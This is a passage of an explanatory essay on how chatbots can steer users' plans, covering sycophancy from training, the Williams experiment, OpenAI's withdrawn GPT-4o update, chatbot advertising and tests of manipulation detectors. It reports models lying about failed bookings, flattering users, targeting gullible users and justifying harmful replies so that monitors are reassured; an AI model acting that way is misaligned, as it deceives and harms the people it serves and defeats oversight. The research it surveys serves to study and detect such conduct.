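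People may also have had firmer plans in the donation experiment. Their provisional sums strongly predicted their final ones, so most already had a fairly good idea of what they wanted to give. Someone who asks for advice about a troubled relationship may have no plan yet, and the chatbot can supply one. Unfamiliar choices, such as the one between savings plans in Greubel, Guhling and Herweg's *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (2026), also seem easier to influence. It is plausible that firmer plans are harder to influence, but none of these trials tested this by randomly varying how settled people's plans were. If they are, a chatbot would have more influence over what Ruth says to her sister, which she hasn't decided, than over her January rule against buying a laptop.

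The results of Cheng and colleagues are consistent with this because their study compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one, whereas Maier and colleagues compared a mostly approving chatbot with no advice. A chatbot that approves of whatever people intend will tend to leave their plans unchanged. When the plan is a charitable donation, that looks like no effect, but someone who has wronged a friend and doesn't plan to apologise misses a chance to reconsider.

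Averages can also hide large changes in both directions. Of the 294 people who received advice about their donation, five changed their provisional amount by more than £50. Two of them had talked to ChatGPT and three to a human adviser. One gave more and four gave less. These changes had little effect on the averages, and nobody can tell whether the advice caused any of them.

The rare cases in Claude's records would be even harder to detect in a trial. If 0.018% of conversations led to an action that the user visibly regretted, a trial with 2,302 people and one conversation each would produce, on average, less than half a case. The recorded conversations also often ran to dozens of exchanges, and the users were sometimes in distress. The trial gave a general sample of adults 20 minutes with a filtered chatbot. Researchers would need about 55,000 participants to expect ten such cases, or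 fewer if they recruited people who already rely on a chatbot to tell them what to say.

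## Why would a system steer users when nobody asked it to?

In the steering experiments, researchers told each chatbot what to promote. A chatbot could also push Ruth towards a new laptop without being told to. It might imitate manipulative passages in the text it learned from. Its training might have rewarded replies that users approved of, or that kept them talking. Or its operator might have tried several versions and kept the one that sold the most laptops, without asking why it did. The remedy would depend on the cause, even if Ruth received the same reply in each case.

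### Imitating human text

Pretraining text includes sales pitches, begging letters and lovers' quarrels, and a model can't predict these well without predicting the manipulative parts. "This offer ends tonight" is a likely line in an advertisement, so if a conversation about a slow laptop starts to resemble one, the model may produce that line even though nobody has rewarded it for selling anything.

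Some of the most detailed evidence on what models learn by imitation concerns sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models, taken from different stages of training. Adding a claim such as "I think the answer is B" shifted the answers of even the models that had only been pretrained, and a professor's claim shifted them more than one from an unreliable source. These models largely kept their answers when a user objected afterwards, whereas every model with further training gave way more often. So if a chatbot goes along with Ruth's remark that her laptop is beyond repair, the habit could come from pretraining, but if it recommends a repair and then backs down when she objects, it probably learned to do that later.

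Developers next tune the model on example conversations, which it also learns to imitate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed three small open models through training. One test scored their advice for validating users, avoiding direct guidance and accepting users' assumptions. The models scored 41–53% after pretraining and about 75–84% after tuning. On another test, in which a user disputes a correct answer, tuning lowered the scores. The models often gave way on this test even before tuning, which seems to conflict with Yao and colleagues' result. However, Yang and colleagues used increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with citations, rather than a bare objection.

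The examples used to train a model may reflect an earlier model's training on approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes tuning models on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. If an existing model had learned to please users, a new model trained on its responses could learn to do the same.

A developer's choice of personality for a model can have a similar side effect. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on the original questions, and by 11.0 points when the user stated a belief. A retailer that only wanted a friendlier assistant might get one that agrees too readily when a customer says her laptop is past repair.

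### Training on approval

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on users' ratings, and the chatbot can answer people like Ruth in two styles. Style A supports the plan they came with, such as paying off a credit card by June. Style B moves them to an easier goal, such as making only the minimum payments until life is less stressful. Users approve of 70% of Style A answers and 80% of Style B answers.

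If p is the probability that the chatbot uses style B, the average approval rate is 0.8p + 0.7(1 − p), or 0.7 + 0.1p. Training doesn't set p directly. It adjusts a number called the logit, z, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so that raising z makes B more likely. The gradient is the rate at which average approval rises as z rises:

p(1 − p)(0.8 − 0.7)

At p = 0.5, the gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.025. With a step size of 1, each step adds the current gradient to z, so the first step raises p from 50% to about 50.6%. After roughly 130 steps, p reaches 90%. By then, the average approval rate has risen from 75% to 79%, which the developer might take for a modest improvement in quality.

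The number of training steps also depends on how likely the behaviour is after pretraining, where the model learns it by imitation. If style B started with a probability of 1%, training on approval would take about 1,080 steps to raise it to 50%, and then the same 130 or so to raise it to 90%.

The gradient formula contains a probability and two approval rates. No term in it represents Ruth's debt or an aim of changing her goal. If users had approved of B only 60% of the time, the same rule would have made B less common. Training still creates an incentive to influence users, because changing a user's goal can raise the score.

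Real training estimates the gradient from a sample of ratings, and developers usually combine approval with other scores, such as accuracy. The 70% and 80% figures are invented, but Claude's users did rate potentially disempowering conversations above average.

### Learning which users to mislead

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) applied this kind of training to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training. They used other language models to play the users. In each round, they trained the model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones, then collected new conversations.

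Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed, and users tended to give bad ratings when told about the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, users were undecided about something risky, such as gambling, and tended to give good ratings later if they went ahead. The model learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead.

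The researchers then ran conversations that resembled therapy, in which only 2% of users would reward the model for encouraging a harmful habit. Those users' profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged them and gave the other users appropriate advice. It still did so when the profiles didn't call anyone gullible. The gradient example helps to explain why. If style B pleases 2% of users and annoys everyone else, a chatbot that must treat everyone alike will drop it. A chatbot that can tell the groups apart has, in effect, a separate p for each, so training can raise p for the 2% while lowering it for everyone else.

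Such targeting is hard to find with general tests. The model trained with a user population that was 2% susceptible scored no worse than the original on standard measures of sycophancy and toxicity. When the researchers had a similar model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful replies as good for the user. They caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its replies.

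Williams and colleagues designed the susceptible users' behavior, and they concede that the setting with undecided users was unrealistic. The experiment shows that training on approval can lead a model to target users who reward harmful replies, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The models were also small by current standards, with at most 27 billion parameters.

Later evidence suggests that ordinary training on preferences has a smaller effect. Yang and colleagues ran three tests on their three models before and after preference training. Sycophancy rose in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Sharma and colleagues likewise found that a preference model did not consistently reward or penalise distorting replies. But this kind of training uses comparisons collected beforehand, while Williams and colleagues kept collecting ratings from the users their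 model was influencing. A 2025 OpenAI update is closer to the Williams experiment.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. By the company's account, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

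The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory and more recent data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI concluded that, together, the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably amplified the problem because it can favour agreeable replies. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which the company admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback.

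OpenAI's checks didn't stop the release of the sycophantic version. It did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the users' response. That response was poor evidence against sycophancy, because a trial that measures whether users are pleased will tend to favour a model that training has made more pleasing.

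OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the explanation doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes. The company also didn't report how many people changed their plans. Still, the model urged impulsive actions without anyone asking for that behaviour. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a launch over it even when users' ratings are good.

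### Which preferences should count?

In the gradient example, the approval rates stayed fixed, but a conversation can also change what Ruth approves of. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem. In the paper, θ stands for a person's state of mind, including beliefs, emotions and preferences, and R_θ stands for the scores a person in that state gives the system's actions. Because those actions can change θ, the person can score the same action differently after the change.

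In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He scores this at −100 at first, but seeing them turns him into a believer, who scores it at +100. If the system's goal is to maximize the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step, showing him the theories loses 100 on the first step and recovers it on the second, so its best policy over any longer period is to convert him. Bob's own preference would change from never being shown the theories to always being shown them.

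Most people would side with the original Bob, but that choice doesn't follow from the mathematics, because the same numbers could describe someone who dreads a first piano lesson and then comes to love playing. Carroll and colleagues therefore argue that a designer has to make a value judgement about whose scores to use, and they compare eight options.

| Objective | Preferences that count | Main cost |
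|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards changing people early if they will be easier to please later |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Permits any influence that the person comes to approve of |
| Initial reward | Those the person started with | Can stop people from changing their minds |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
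| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | Those at the present step, ignoring later ones | Makes the system less capable and still allows clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
| Unambiguous improvement | All of them: every version of the person must find the result at least as good as having no system | Often allows only inaction |

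Suppose a chatbot leaves Ruth caring more about a fast computer than about finishing by June. She ends up approving of the £900 purchase, which she would have condemned at the start. The last objective might allow the chatbot to point out her interest rates, if Ruth would be glad of the help both before and after. It would rule out the purchase if, in January, she would have preferred to have no chatbot at all.

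Training a system to look only a short way ahead doesn't stop it from steering users. A system trained one reply at a time can't learn a strategy that needs ten replies, but it can learn to use clickbait, because its training doesn't account for the trust that users lose later. Training over a longer period accounts for that loss, but it also rewards slower kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues liken standard training on human ratings to the final-reward objective, because people rate a reply after it has influenced them.

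Carroll and colleagues' examples are deliberately simple, and they show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. The analysis also assumes that the designer knows everyone's preferences and what would happen if the system did nothing. In practice the choice may be less hopeless than the table suggests, since people often help friends whose priorities are changing, without having a theory of whose preferences count. Carroll and colleagues also suggest letting people score the changes themselves, which would take account of the preference-change preferences described earlier.

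### Commercial pressure

An operator can introduce steering without asking for it. For example, a retailer might test a "friendly" chatbot against a "thorough" one and keep whichever sells more laptops. If the friendly one sells more because it exaggerates the danger of a breakdown, the retailer has selected a chatbot that scares customers into buying, while believing that its friendliness raised sales.

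Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn predict a much larger market in *Beware the Intention Economy* (2024). According to Fast Company Middle East, they define an intention economy as "a digital marketplace for commodified signals of 'intent'". Social media companies sell people's attention. SciTechDaily reports Chaudhary's argument that, because people tell chatbots what they are planning, the logical next step is to forecast their intentions and sell their desires before people fully understand those desires themselves. The same systems can also persuade, so a company could change a plan as well as predict it. In a University of Cambridge press release, Penn warns of a "gold rush" for those who steer and sell intentions unless governments regulate it, though he doesn't think these developments are necessarily bad. The argument is a forecast based on technical and critical literature about what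 such tools could do, not a measurement of an existing market.

Advertising in ChatGPT now provides a partial check on it. OpenAI began testing adverts in February 2026, and by October they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company matches adverts to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and responses to adverts. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) reports that a language model interprets what the user wants over several messages and the system runs an auction among advertisers.

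This is close to the first half of Chaudhary and Penn's prediction, because OpenAI infers what people are planning and sells advertising space beside the conversation. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) promotes this advertising service under the heading "Where decisions take shape" and mentions people planning renovations or looking for jobs. But OpenAI doesn't sell these inferences to advertisers. Advertisers receive totals, such as views and clicks, and can't read the chats. According to Southern's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (2026), they also can't see the search queries that OpenAI's system writes to match adverts to conversations.

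OpenAI also says that adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It labels them as sponsored, separates them visually from the answer, and keeps them away from topics such as health and politics. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the system that selects adverts runs separately from the one that writes replies. The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent* reports that chief executive Sam Altman has promised not to accept money to influence an answer. Pixel Envy's *Ads in Artificial Intelligence*, however, calls the adverts barely distinguished from the answers.

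If the promise holds, Ruth is better protected than the people in the book experiment, where the chatbot promoted products through its own descriptions. Outsiders could test the promise by asking the same shopping questions on accounts with and without adverts and comparing the recommendations.

The promise protects Ruth less once she clicks on an advert. In September 2026 OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which let people who click on an advert talk to an agent sponsored by a business, according to *Reimagining advertising with AI*. If the laptop retailer sponsors the agent, separating adverts from ChatGPT's answers doesn't make the agent's advice independent.

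Advertising could also affect ChatGPT's own answers, even if no advertiser pays for a particular reply. More conversations give OpenAI more chances to show adverts, and in 2025 the company was already considering usage patterns when it tested new versions. A version that kept Ruth comparing laptops might do well in such a test. This effect is possible but undocumented, and OpenAI says it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user.

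### Training remedies

Developers can subtract a penalty for sycophancy from the training score. In the gradient example, taking 15 points off style B would leave it at 65%, below A's 70%, so training would make B rarer. But this works only if the developer can recognise style B. Williams and colleagues tried a related approach, using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. It often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them, which the filter was less likely to catch.

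The researchers also mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of it, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy-like conversations. But they improved the model's results on general tests, so a developer could have concluded that the problem was solved.

Yang and colleagues recommend intervening earlier, by selecting and altering the data used for pretraining and for tuning on examples. In each model, they found a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy, and the datasets that activated it most strongly were all sets of example conversations. Those datasets are therefore good candidates for cleaning, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the measure doesn't prove the datasets cause sycophancy.

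Another remedy, tested in *RLHS* (2025), is to have evaluators rate advice only after they see a simulation of its consequences. Suppose that, after seeing the likely state of their finances in June, users approved of style A 75% of the time and style B 55%. At p = 0.5 the gradient would be 0.25 × (0.55 − 0.75), or −0.05, and training would make B rarer. Across three simulated advice tasks and experiments with people, the method served users' interests significantly better than training on immediate ratings, and satisfaction stayed high. The researchers warn that a simple simulation may miss consequences that unfold in several stages.

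Hindsight is less help in judging a chatbot's advice when the chatbot has also changed the user's standards. If it has persuaded Ruth that the June date never mattered, she may see an unpaid balance and still approve of the advice that led to it.

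## Can manipulative steering be spotted in the transcript?

When advice has changed a user's standards, that user is poorly placed to judge it. Few of the people who chose a book with a persuading chatbot noticed any bias. Someone else could review the conversation instead, and software can review far more conversations than researchers can recruit people for.

Anna Gausen, in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK AI Security Institute, ranks five methods from the simplest and cheapest to the most demanding:

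1. Refusal tests check whether a model goes along with a request to influence someone.
2. Automated conversations pair the model with a simulated user for several turns.
3. Red teaming has experts try to provoke bad behaviour.
4. Usage monitoring analyses the records of real conversations.
5. Randomised trials measure what happens to people.

The first two are the most common, because developers can run them regularly. In a refusal test, a developer might ask a model to frighten a retailer's customers into replacing laptops that still work. The model passes if it declines, but the test doesn't show how it would treat Ruth under ordinary sales instructions. Simulated conversations could show that, and records of real conversations would show how it treats actual customers. Gausen prefers trials for measuring effects, because a persuasive argument's effect depends on who reads it, what they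 already thought, and how long they have been talking to the system.

### Building and checking an LLM judge

Reading thousands of conversations by hand is slow, so researchers often use an LLM judge. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* used one, prompted with a few examples, to check whether a chatbot's reply contained any of the eight manipulative cues described earlier. Spotting these cues takes judgement. If a chatbot tells Ruth that she could lose her job when her laptop dies, the judge has to decide whether that is an exaggeration, and the transcript may not contain enough information about her job or laptop to settle it.

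To check the judge, the researchers collected 499 model replies from 271 conversations, some with simulated users and some from early versions of their experiments. Crowd workers supplied 5,401 labels, and experts and members of the team added more. On clear examples, labelled by two to five outside experts, the judge was right 94.8% of the time. It found 93.8% of the cues, and 92.8% of the replies it flagged contained one.

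The researchers then tested the new judge on harder cases. For each cue, two people labeled up to 100 replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, which excluded the obviously innocent ones. The new judge matched their labels only 57.3% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

The people's labels weren't a dependable standard either. Experts labelled a small sample of the hard cases, and the researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.046 between the experts and the lay labellers. Even 0.15 is close to chance, though the researchers may be right that the difference is a sign that the judge identified the cues more consistently than laypeople did. For borderline replies there may be no agreed answer for a judge to learn. Its counts can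 still help to compare two sets of instructions, provided it makes similar mistakes on both, but they are weak evidence that a particular reply manipulated Ruth.

### Testing with simulated users

The DeepMind researchers also ran their policy conversations with a language model playing the participant. When the chatbot had instructions to manipulate, the judge found cues in 64.5% of replies to the simulated participant, compared with 30.3% with real people. When the chatbot had only a hidden goal, the rates were 22.3% with the simulated participant and 8.8% with real people. When its instructions were to help the simulated participant decide, the rate was 1.9%.

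The researchers attribute the gap to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. The simulated participants followed profiles that set their expertise and resistance, and some were told to challenge the chatbot's advice. A chatbot that meets steady resistance has more chances to use guilt or fear. Because no real person could be harmed, the researchers could also give the chatbot more adversarial instructions, which may explain part of the gap. Simulated conversations are therefore better for finding out what a model might do than for estimating how often it does it.

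Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025), in *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, used simulated users to test whether manipulation can be detected. The users had personalities from an existing dataset and faced eight decisions, from what to have for lunch to whether to report wrongdoing at work. About four in five of the assistants were meant to help, and the rest were instructed to steer the user toward a choice that went against the user's goals.

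The detector was a language model that first summarised what each party seemed to be trying to achieve, then used the summary and the conversation to judge whether there was manipulation. When it had to answer yes or no, it wrongly flagged only about 0.2% of helpful assistants, but it missed 73% of malicious ones. Having it give a score from 0 to 10, with 2 as the cut-off, reduced the misses to 20%. False alarms rose to 2% of helpful assistants, and to 7% in the dilemma about reporting wrongdoing. The researchers chose the cut-off that performed best, so it might do less well on new conversations.

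Some of the assistants planned their approach before speaking to the user. They tended to agree with the user's goal first and then dwell on its drawbacks, whereas assistants without a plan often contradicted the user outright. Planning lowered the manipulation scores in every scenario. It also raised the share of users who accepted the harmful recommendation, from 2% to 15% after one recommendation and from 6% to 36% when the assistant could reply to an objection. These users were language models, so the percentages are weak evidence of how people would respond. But the results suggest that a detector could have the most trouble catching the assistants that steer users most effectively.

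A larger study, *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, including shopping and life planning. Each conversation had four turns, with GPT-4o playing the user. Another copy of GPT-4o scored 15 strategies from 0 to 10, for a maximum total of 150.

| Route | Strategies |
|---|---|
| Facts and reasoning | Inventing facts; faking authority; doubling down on an error; denying what the user experienced; blurring definitions; blaming the user for an outside problem |
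| Feelings | Echoing a mistaken belief; flattery or excessive sympathy; false urgency; encouraging dependence; emotional blackmail |
| Hidden strategy | Bluffing; conceding a minor point as bait; pretending to share the user's goals; pretending to be neutral or less capable |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points, clearly above the other nine. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite similar general ability, so capable models don't always score high. The most common strategies were flattery and the two kinds of pretence in the last row. In 13,000 conversations, the judge never found a model doubling down on an error or denying the user's experience. These blunt tactics are the easiest to recognise, and Yue and colleagues suspect that safety training has removed them.

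The totals are less informative than the rankings. Every model received a hidden target and a description of the user's weaknesses, so the test didn't measure what models do unprompted. The judge had instructions not to give a zero lightly and to count even one superfluous sympathetic sentence. Fourteen people also scored 1,680 of the conversations. Their scores, adjusted for how harshly each person marked, had a correlation of 0.46 with the judge's, which shows some agreement but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

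Yue and colleagues also report that simulated users resisted less when models manipulated more (correlation −0.89). This isn't good evidence of an effect on people, because the simulated users were told to waver 30–60% of the time when the chatbot touched on a weakness, and the same judge scored both manipulation and resistance.

### Do the scores track how far people move?

A more direct check is to run detectors on conversations with real people whose beliefs were measured before and after. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Hidden Puppet Master* with 1,035 people in the US and UK. Each person chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. The investing statement was that putting in more money is generally beneficial, even when the risk is high. Participants then talked to GPT-4o for five to ten turns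 and rated the statement again.

A third of participants talked to a version of GPT-4o with a harmful hidden aim, such as getting people to spend more or depend on it. Another third talked to a version with a benign hidden aim, such as pointing out cheaper alternatives, and the rest talked to a version with none. Harmful aims moved people about 10 points in the intended direction, and benign ones produced no clear movement. The researchers suggest that many people already agreed with the benign position and had little room to move towards it. Giving the chatbot a personal profile of the user made no detectable difference.

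The team then had GPT-4o apply prompts from earlier work on detecting manipulation to all 1,035 conversations, and compared nine resulting scores with how far each person's rating had moved in either direction. Eight of the nine, including scores for truthfulness and fairness and yes-or-no verdicts on manipulation, had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. The ninth, a simple rating of how persuasive the conversation was overall, had a correlation of only 0.14.

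The detectors may work despite this result. People's ratings varied widely whether or not the chatbot had a hidden aim, with a standard deviation of about 22 points in both cases. On average, a hidden aim of either kind added 4.4 points. Even someone who knew for certain which chatbots had a hidden aim could have predicted people's shifts with a correlation of only about 0.09. So a detector could recognise every manipulative conversation and still do badly on this test. As Shen and colleagues put it, recognising manipulation in a text and predicting how far a person's belief will change are different tasks. An operator therefore can't use a low manipulation score as proof that its chatbot doesn't change customers' beliefs, which fits the weak link between cues and effects in the DeepMind trial.

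Asking models to predict the shift directly worked better. Four models read each conversation, the statement and the person's first rating, then predicted the second rating. Their predicted shifts correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. Adding the person's age, personality and other details made little consistent difference.

| Model, without personal details | Correlation with real shift | Average predicted shift (real average: 3.3) |
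|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 3.2 |

According to the paper's abstract, models systematically underestimate the size of the shift. In its results, GPT-4o did underestimate it, but Gemini and Llama overestimated it, and DeepSeek was almost exactly right on average. Even GPT-4o's estimates for individuals were typically off by about 14 points.

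The models may have succeeded partly for reasons that have little to do with steering. They had access to the user's replies as well as the chatbot's, and a reply such as "you're right, I'll order it tonight" reveals a change of mind whatever caused it. The first rating also helps with prediction, because someone who starts at 5 has far more room to rise than to fall. A predictor of this kind might detect that Ruth's plan has changed, but not whether she received good advice or a sales pitch. The study also measured general beliefs rather than plans.

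### Steering that leaves no cue

All eight cues in the DeepMind judge are things a chatbot says. Suppose Ruth's chatbot describes three laptops accurately and politely, puts the £900 one first, and never mentions the £40 repair. Nothing it says appeals to guilt or fear or makes a false promise, so a cue detector has nothing to flag.

No detector that reads only the transcript can always identify manipulative steering. Two customers with broken laptops could have identical conversations with an AI that never mentions repair, even though one laptop needs a £40 part and the other is beyond repair. Leaving out repair steers the first customer but is sensible for the second. To tell the cases apart, a reviewer needs information from outside the conversation, such as the repair price or the operator's instructions.

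The order of a list is similarly hard to judge, because some laptop has to come first, but a preference can show up across many conversations. If three laptops suit customers equally well, each should come first in about 100 of 300 conversations. If the £900 model came first in 180, chance would be very unlikely to explain it, even though each list would look normal on its own. The reviewer would still have to rule out innocent reasons, such as a better battery. The cleanest way to do this is to send the chatbot the same questions with and without the retailer's instructions and compare the lists. Salvi and colleagues chose which books were sponsored at random, so they could see that their chatbot attached caveats to the unsponsored ones.

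### Why most alarms would be false

Even when steering shows in the words, its rarity makes it hard to detect reliably. Nobody has measured how often chatbots steer people in ordinary use, but Anthropic's figure for severe potential for action distortion, about 1 in 6,000 conversations, gives a sense of scale. Suppose a detector catches 95% of such cases (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of all other conversations (its specificity).

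Of 600,000 conversations, 100 would be real cases, and the detector would flag 95 of them. It would also flag 1% of the other 599,900, which is 5,999 false alarms. Only 95 of its 6,094 alarms, about 1.6%, would be right. The table applies the same calculation to the two versions of the detector that Pi and colleagues tested, assuming both versions performed as well on real conversations as on simulated ones.

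| Detector | Real cases caught, of 100 | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 95 | 5,999 | 1.6% |
| Pi and colleagues, score from 0 to 10 | 80 | about 11,900 | 0.7% |
| Pi and colleagues, yes or no | 27 | about 1,400 | 1.9% |

In the simulations, where nearly one in five assistants was malicious, about 90% of the score-based detector's alarms were correct. If real cases were as rare as 1 in 6,000, the same error rates would make more than 99% of its alarms false.

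Detectors can still narrow the search. The first one in the table would reduce 600,000 conversations to about 6,000 for closer reading while missing only five real cases. A second check on those, with the same accuracy and independent errors, would leave about 90 real cases and 60 false alarms. In practice the errors wouldn't be independent, because different language models are likely to misclassify the same conversations.

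Small errors would also distort any estimate of how common steering is, as with the figures for Claude. A specificity of 98.9% instead of 99% would add about 600 false alarms, six times the number of real cases.

The detector's alarms are much more reliable when one operator is suspected of steering many of its customers. If a retailer's chatbot steered half its customers, about 99% of the alarms in its conversations would be correct. Regulators or journalists could therefore learn more by sampling a few hundred conversations from each of several retailers than by scanning everything for isolated cases.

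### Reading the model's reasoning and internal activity

Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and this text might reveal a purpose that isn't visible in the answer. In the study by Yue and colleagues, the model wrote a private analysis before each reply, covering the user's state and how it would pursue its hidden target. The judge read both the analysis and the reply, looking for strategies that the model had planned in private and then carried out. This let it identify a chatbot that was only pretending to be neutral, which is almost impossible from the reply alone. If the reasoning in Ruth's case included "don't mention the repair", it would expose the omission too.

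But these models had a target and were prompted to say how they would reach it. A chatbot that had learned from users' approval to steer them might never describe a target. The models that Williams and colleagues trained on feedback almost always justified their harmful replies as good for the user, so a judge looking for an admission of manipulation would have been reassured. Outsiders may not be able to see a model's reasoning at all.

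Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes a conversation. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to identify one property from this activity. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025), cited by Shen and colleagues, applies such probes to persuasion in multi-turn conversations. Steering vectors are patterns added to the internal activity to change the model's behaviour. Gausen describes a month-long trial with 3,500 people, led by Hannah Kirk, that used them to vary how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user. If adding a pattern produces a behaviour, checking for that pattern might help detect the behaviour, although the trial used the vectors only for control.

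Neither method has yet been shown to catch a chatbot redirecting someone's plan. A probe learns from labelled examples, so if people can't agree on which replies are manipulative, it will learn from inconsistent labels. It also needs access to the model's internals, which the company's staff have but Ruth doesn't.

### Showing users the tactics as they happen

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested whether people resist steering better when they can see it. They recruited 488 people in the US to ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. About half used an ordinary chat window and the rest used DISARM, an interface that marks manipulative tactics.

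After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM displayed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under a reply showed whether it contained emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking the reply highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic, and described the hidden aim it might serve. If a chatbot told Ruth that nobody in her line of work still used a laptop like hers, she would see a "social" tag and could open an explanation of pressure to conform. A summary counted the tactics used so far.

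Without DISARM, people moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. With it, they moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. This benefit was much clearer than that of the "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment, perhaps because DISARM marked the arguments themselves and explained what they were for. However, the effect of the tags can't be separated from that of the initial notice, and people who have just learned that a chatbot is manipulative may be reluctant to report that it persuaded them.

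Smith and colleagues asked people whether they planned to act on the advice, but didn't observe any decisions. Those with DISARM were less inclined to act on it, by about half a standard deviation. Their opinion of the chatbot's ethics and intentions fell further, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. Most of them didn't confront the chatbot. They carried on without any resistance in 40% of their messages and challenged its motives in fewer than 5%. People were about six times as likely to dispute what the chatbot said as its motives for saying it.

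Users with DISARM rated their trust in the chatbot's good intentions at 3.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.0 for users without it. The lower rating was more accurate in this experiment, because the chatbot was working against them. After learning this at the end, both groups trusted AI assistants in general less than they had at the start, and the belief that assistants have users' interests at heart fell more among those who had used DISARM.

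The tags were also unusually reliable. The chatbot chose a tactic before writing each reply, and DISARM took the tag from that plan. A real product would seldom have access to the plans of another company's chatbot, so it would have to infer the tactic from the text. When two of the researchers tried this on 100 replies, they agreed with each other only moderately, and a language model barely agreed with either of them, so the team abandoned the idea. If the detector were that poor, or if it were good but manipulation were rare, most of the tags Ruth saw would appear under honest replies. Everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the results can't show how much good advice people would reject because of a false tag.

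## Can something without intentions manipulate?

The researchers in the DISARM experiment gave every chatbot a hidden aim. Suppose instead that a laptop retailer lets software test many versions of its chatbot and keep whichever sells the most. The winning version keeps bringing Ruth back to the £900 laptop. When she mentions the £40 repair, it agrees that a repair is possible, then describes people who lost their work when an old machine failed. Such losses do happen, but the chatbot makes them sound far more likely than they are. Ruth doesn't notice the pattern, becomes more afraid than she has reason to be, and buys the laptop. Nobody at the retailer wrote these replies, asked for them or knew about them.

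If manipulation is influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, a conversational AI can manipulate users even if it has no intentions. Many philosophers would disagree, because they think manipulation also requires intent.

### Three accounts that require intention

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as deliberately influencing someone's decisions in a hidden way, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is hidden if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting their decision. The weaknesses include biases that most people share, such as anchoring on the first price they see, and personal ones, such as Ruth's fear of losing her photographs. If Ruth notices someone trying to make her feel guilty, that person has tried to manipulate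 her but failed.

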